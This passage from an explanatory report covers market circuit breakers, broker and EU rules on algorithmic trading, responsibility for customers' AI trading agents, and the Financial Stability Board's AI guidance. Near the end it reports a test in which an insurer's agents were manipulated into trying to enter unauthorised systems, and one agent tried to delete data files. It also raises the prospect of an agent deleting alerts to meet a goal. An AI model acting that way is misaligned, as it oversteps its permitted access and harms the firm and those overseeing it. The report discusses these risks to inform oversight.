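The thresholds were higher in 2010 and were based on the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell about 9% in the Flash Crash, less than the 10% then needed for a halt. Today's rule would have stopped trading, because the S&P 500 fell more than 8%.

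The 7% level triggered halts on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so on the first three it ended below the level that triggered the halt. Those further falls don't show that the halts failed, because investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although those exchanges operate the halts.

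China's circuit breaker did much worse. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index moved 7%. It took effect on January 1, 2016, and closed the market on January 4 and again on January 7, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended it from January 8.

The distance between thresholds may explain part of the difference.

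| Market | Fall that triggered the first halt | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, October 27, 1997 | 350 points on the Dow, about 4.5% | 550 points, about 7.1% | Reached in about 24 minutes, and the market closed early |
| China, January 4, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached in about six minutes |
| China, January 7, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached in about two minutes |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Not reached on any of the days |

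When trading resumed in China, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would halt it until the next day. In the United States in 2020, the market had to fall another six points to trigger the next halt, which would have lasted only 15 minutes. But these are only a few episodes in very different markets. Chinese investors were also worried that a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and American authorities took emergency measures to support the economy in March 2020.

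The 1997 halt shows a different mistake, which was to set the thresholds in points. Share prices had risen so much since then that a 550-point fall no longer represented a crisis. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, thought the early close was unnecessary. Percentage thresholds solve that problem for an index, but a fixed dollar limit on a firm's orders can become outdated in the same way.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

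Suppose a fund has to raise cash today and the index is down 6%. If the fund waits, a halt at 7% may prevent it from selling, so it sells now. If enough funds do this, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

The theory is sound under some conditions. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about a share's prospects. In the model, the possibility of a halt lowers the price, increases volatility and makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The result concerns a halt that investors can anticipate, so it doesn't apply directly to a firm's private limits, which outsiders don't know.

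Evidence from real halts is harder to interpret. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied the New York halt of 1997 and described a magnet effect, but traders also sell faster when prices fall for reasons unrelated to a halt. The Chinese securities regulator blamed a magnet effect when it suspended the breaker, but denied that the breaker was the main cause of the fall. The American halts of 2020 are a poor test because on three of the four days the index fell 7% within minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush to sell before the halt.

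Halts don't reliably calm trading afterwards either. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared New York halts in single shares with similar periods without a halt, matched by price move. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. Exchanges often called those halts because a company was about to publish news, so the news may still explain some of the difference.

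These studies mostly describe people and older programs. An AI trading agent could read the exchange's rulebook and work out in advance when to leave the market, which might strengthen the magnet effect. Wider gaps between thresholds and short halts would reduce the benefit of leaving early.

### What American brokers have to check

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, covers brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The credit and capital limits apply to the total across orders, so splitting a large trade into small orders shouldn't avoid them.

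With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It can't rely on a customer's promise that the customer's software is safe. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule lets brokers set their own numerical limits and doesn't mention a kill switch by name. It was already in force at the time of Knight Capital's 2012 accident, and the SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. Knight had a position limit, but it couldn't stop any orders, so requiring a brake helps only if someone tests whether it works.

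### What the European rules add

The European Union's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, is more detailed. It applies to investment firms whose software decides when to trade, at what price or how much, with little or no human involvement. These firms must:

- limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages sent to an exchange
- disable a strategy automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until staff switch it back on
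- be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once
- monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- test their algorithms and release them with limits on how much they can trade
- review their systems every year, including a test with twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months

Knight's faulty router kept executing orders it had already filled, so an automatic limit on repeated executions might have stopped it. But Citigroup's London desk was already subject to British rules requiring this kind of limit in 2022, and even detailed rules may not ensure that a firm sets its limits at a sensible level.

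The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, covers computer failures and intrusions at banks, payment firms, brokers, exchanges and other financial companies. These firms must design their networks so that they can cut or divide connections instantly to stop a problem from spreading. They may use software that isolates affected systems automatically, but DORA doesn't require them to let it shut down payments. Firms must also test and approve changes to their systems, which can conflict with pressure to patch quickly.

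Whether the cause is a language model or a broken cable, a firm has to send its supervisor a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to listed "high-risk" uses, for which people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud or trade shares. A bank that used its fraud score to decide who gets a loan might still fall under the strict rules, because they depend more on how a model is used than on what it is called.

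Other duties in the AI Act apply to developers of general-purpose models, including the models used in some trading agents. EU data protection law also gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A long account freeze might qualify, although the law has exceptions.

### Who is responsible for a customer's agent?

Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported that Robinhood caps what a customer's agent can spend by giving it a separate account. This cap doesn't stop the agent from trading when its losses reach a set level.

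Suppose the agent reads a false headline and sells the customer's entire $30,000 holding. The broker's system checks the order under Rule 15c3-5. The order goes through because its size is ordinary, its price is close to the market, the customer owns the shares, and it isn't a duplicate. The rule doesn't require the broker to check the headline or ask why the agent sold.

| Rule | Who has the main duties | What it means for a customer's agent |
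|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with access to an exchange | The broker must check the agent's orders, but not its reasoning |
| RTS 6 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | A private customer isn't normally covered, but a broker that runs its own agent may be |
| DORA | Financial companies and their critical technology suppliers | The broker must protect its systems, but the customer has no duties |
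| AI Act | Developers of AI systems, and organisations that use them | The developer may have duties, but private, non-professional use is exempt |

Laws against market manipulation also cover customers, but they are hard to apply when an agent learns to manipulate the price without anyone intending it. American fraud cases, for example, usually depend on what a person knew or meant to do.

In a June letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins, seven members of the House of Representatives asked who is responsible for the agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, pointed out that brokers, in their disclaimers, deny controlling, supervising, monitoring or auditing the agents. The letter's 13 questions include whether a broker has fewer duties when a customer chooses an outside agent, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. The members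 also ask whether the SEC has required any limits on funding, positions or order size, and whether it needs more power from Congress.

A disclaimer about an agent's advice doesn't release a broker from checking the agent's orders. It is less clear who owes the customer good advice. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but when the agent is an outside one, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. That argument is weaker if the agent is built into the broker's own app.

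The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. The personal blog elmerdata.ai found no public reply by August 13, though there may have been a private or later one. The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software. FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC, was still asking firms about their use of agents in January, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

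### Do 72% of American banks lack a kill switch?

The widely repeated figure suggesting that most American banks couldn't switch off a faulty model comes from a survey of 230 American banking professionals, not a count of banks with kill switches. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, published the survey as its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026).

The survey asked respondents to choose, from four answers, the area of AI incident response in which their institution was least prepared. Of the respondents, 37.83% chose reporting failures to regulators and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols. These add up to 72%, but more than half of that total is about reporting rather than kill switches.

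The 34% doesn't show how many banks lack a kill switch either. A respondent whose bank has a good switch could still pick it as the weakest of four strong areas, and one whose bank has no switch could pick regulatory reporting instead. The answers would add up to 100% even if every bank had all four. The respondents were also individuals, and several may have worked for the same bank.

The meaning changed as the finding spread. The company's own press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), described the 34.35% as people who said the protocols "aren't in place". American Banker then ran the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, although the article gave the actual question and the two separate figures. Shortening that headline to kill switches alone omits failure reporting, which accounted for the larger share of the 72%. Corporate Compliance Insights correctly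 described the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

The survey suggests that many bankers worry about stopping a faulty model. A better survey would ask each bank whether it has a kill switch, who may use it, and how long the last drill took.

### The Financial Stability Board's final advice

On October 15, 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. Turner (2026) lists the FSB's 12 practices in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*. Four concern managing the whole organisation, and eight concern particular AI systems, from choosing the technology to testing it and managing outside suppliers. One of the 12 is human oversight in proportion to each system's risk, complexity and autonomy.

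All 12 practices are voluntary. In July, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation of the draft, described them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. National regulators could use the practices in their own rules, but a firm doesn't break the law just by ignoring them.

The June draft recommended that one or two people approve any payment an agent makes above a set value, according to The Asian Banker. Agents would have limited access to payment systems, and firms would record every transaction. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported that firms could also adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

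JPMorgan Chase objected to that phrase. It wanted firms to be able to trace which person, program or other agent had started or approved an action, without pretending the agent was an employee. The final version dropped the idea. It warns instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

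This was a sensible change. A bank can usually assume that an employee told to "reduce the backlog of alerts" won't delete the alerts, but it shouldn't assume this about an agent. Turner describes a case from the FSB's report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

Under the final version, firms should also set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. This is stronger than a general call for oversight, but firms still choose the triggers.

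Some regulators are also testing AI that checks other AI. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a group of markets regulators, calls this "AI as a judge" in a supervisory toolkit finalised in May, according to The Asian Banker. A second model can check far more decisions than a person can, but if it resembles the first, it may miss the same mistakes, a weakness that a fixed limit on order size doesn't have.

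### Could a regulator stop only the faulty AI?

Existing market-wide halts stop everyone from trading. In June, Breeden raised the possibility of a more specific brake, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. This was one of several ideas to explore in the Bank of England's simulation work, not a proposed rule. Another was to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

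A brake that stopped only AI orders would need a way to identify them. European firms already have to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm, but the mark also covers simple programs that split large orders. An order from a retail customer's AI agent may look identical to one from the customer. Regulators would need a new label for AI orders, and firms would have to apply it honestly, including when a person clicks "approve" on a model's suggestion.

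Stopping AI systems could also remove buyers. Suppose that in one minute AI systems want to sell $500 million of shares and buy $600 million, while everyone else wants to sell $200 million and buy $50 million. Sell orders exceed buy orders by $50 million. If the authorities stop all the AI systems, the gap grows to $150 million, and the price probably falls faster.

A brake that stops only a single faulty model would avoid some of this, but someone would have to identify that model during a crash that might last only minutes. Wang and Saxena's freeze didn't require this step because it reacted to the price and blocked all the agents' orders, but their simulated market always had other buyers.

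### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Most of the rules above are technology-neutral, meaning that they regulate what a firm does and not which kind of software it uses.

There is a good case for rules that don't single out AI. A $4 million order that should have been $40,000 does the same damage whether the cause is a typing mistake, old code or a language model, and the same check on order size stops all three. A rule written for today's language models could soon be out of date, and it might tempt firms to relabel their software or keep using a worse program because it faces fewer rules. Most recorded accidents involved fixed-rule programs and people, so a law that covered only AI would have missed them.

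Breeden wants central banks to keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough. She noted that existing frameworks weren't designed for autonomous agents and that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. American banks have a more immediate gap, because the guidance they would normally rely on leaves out the relevant kinds of AI, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

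Rules that treat human and AI orders alike seem adequate for checking orders, but much less so for assigning responsibility. A broker's system can reject an oversized order regardless of who or what wrote it. But when a customer, a model developer and a broker have each contributed to a bad trade, rules that assume a person or a firm made the decision may leave nobody clearly responsible. These rules also don't address many small agents selling together, since each one can stay within its own limits.

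Regulators could fill these gaps without separate rules for AI. They could require brokers to cap the total trading of any automated customer account, record whether software chose each trade, and provide an off switch that does not rely on the agent. The same requirements would apply whether a customer used a fixed-rule program or a language model, and the records would give supervisors some of the data they now lack about how agents behave.
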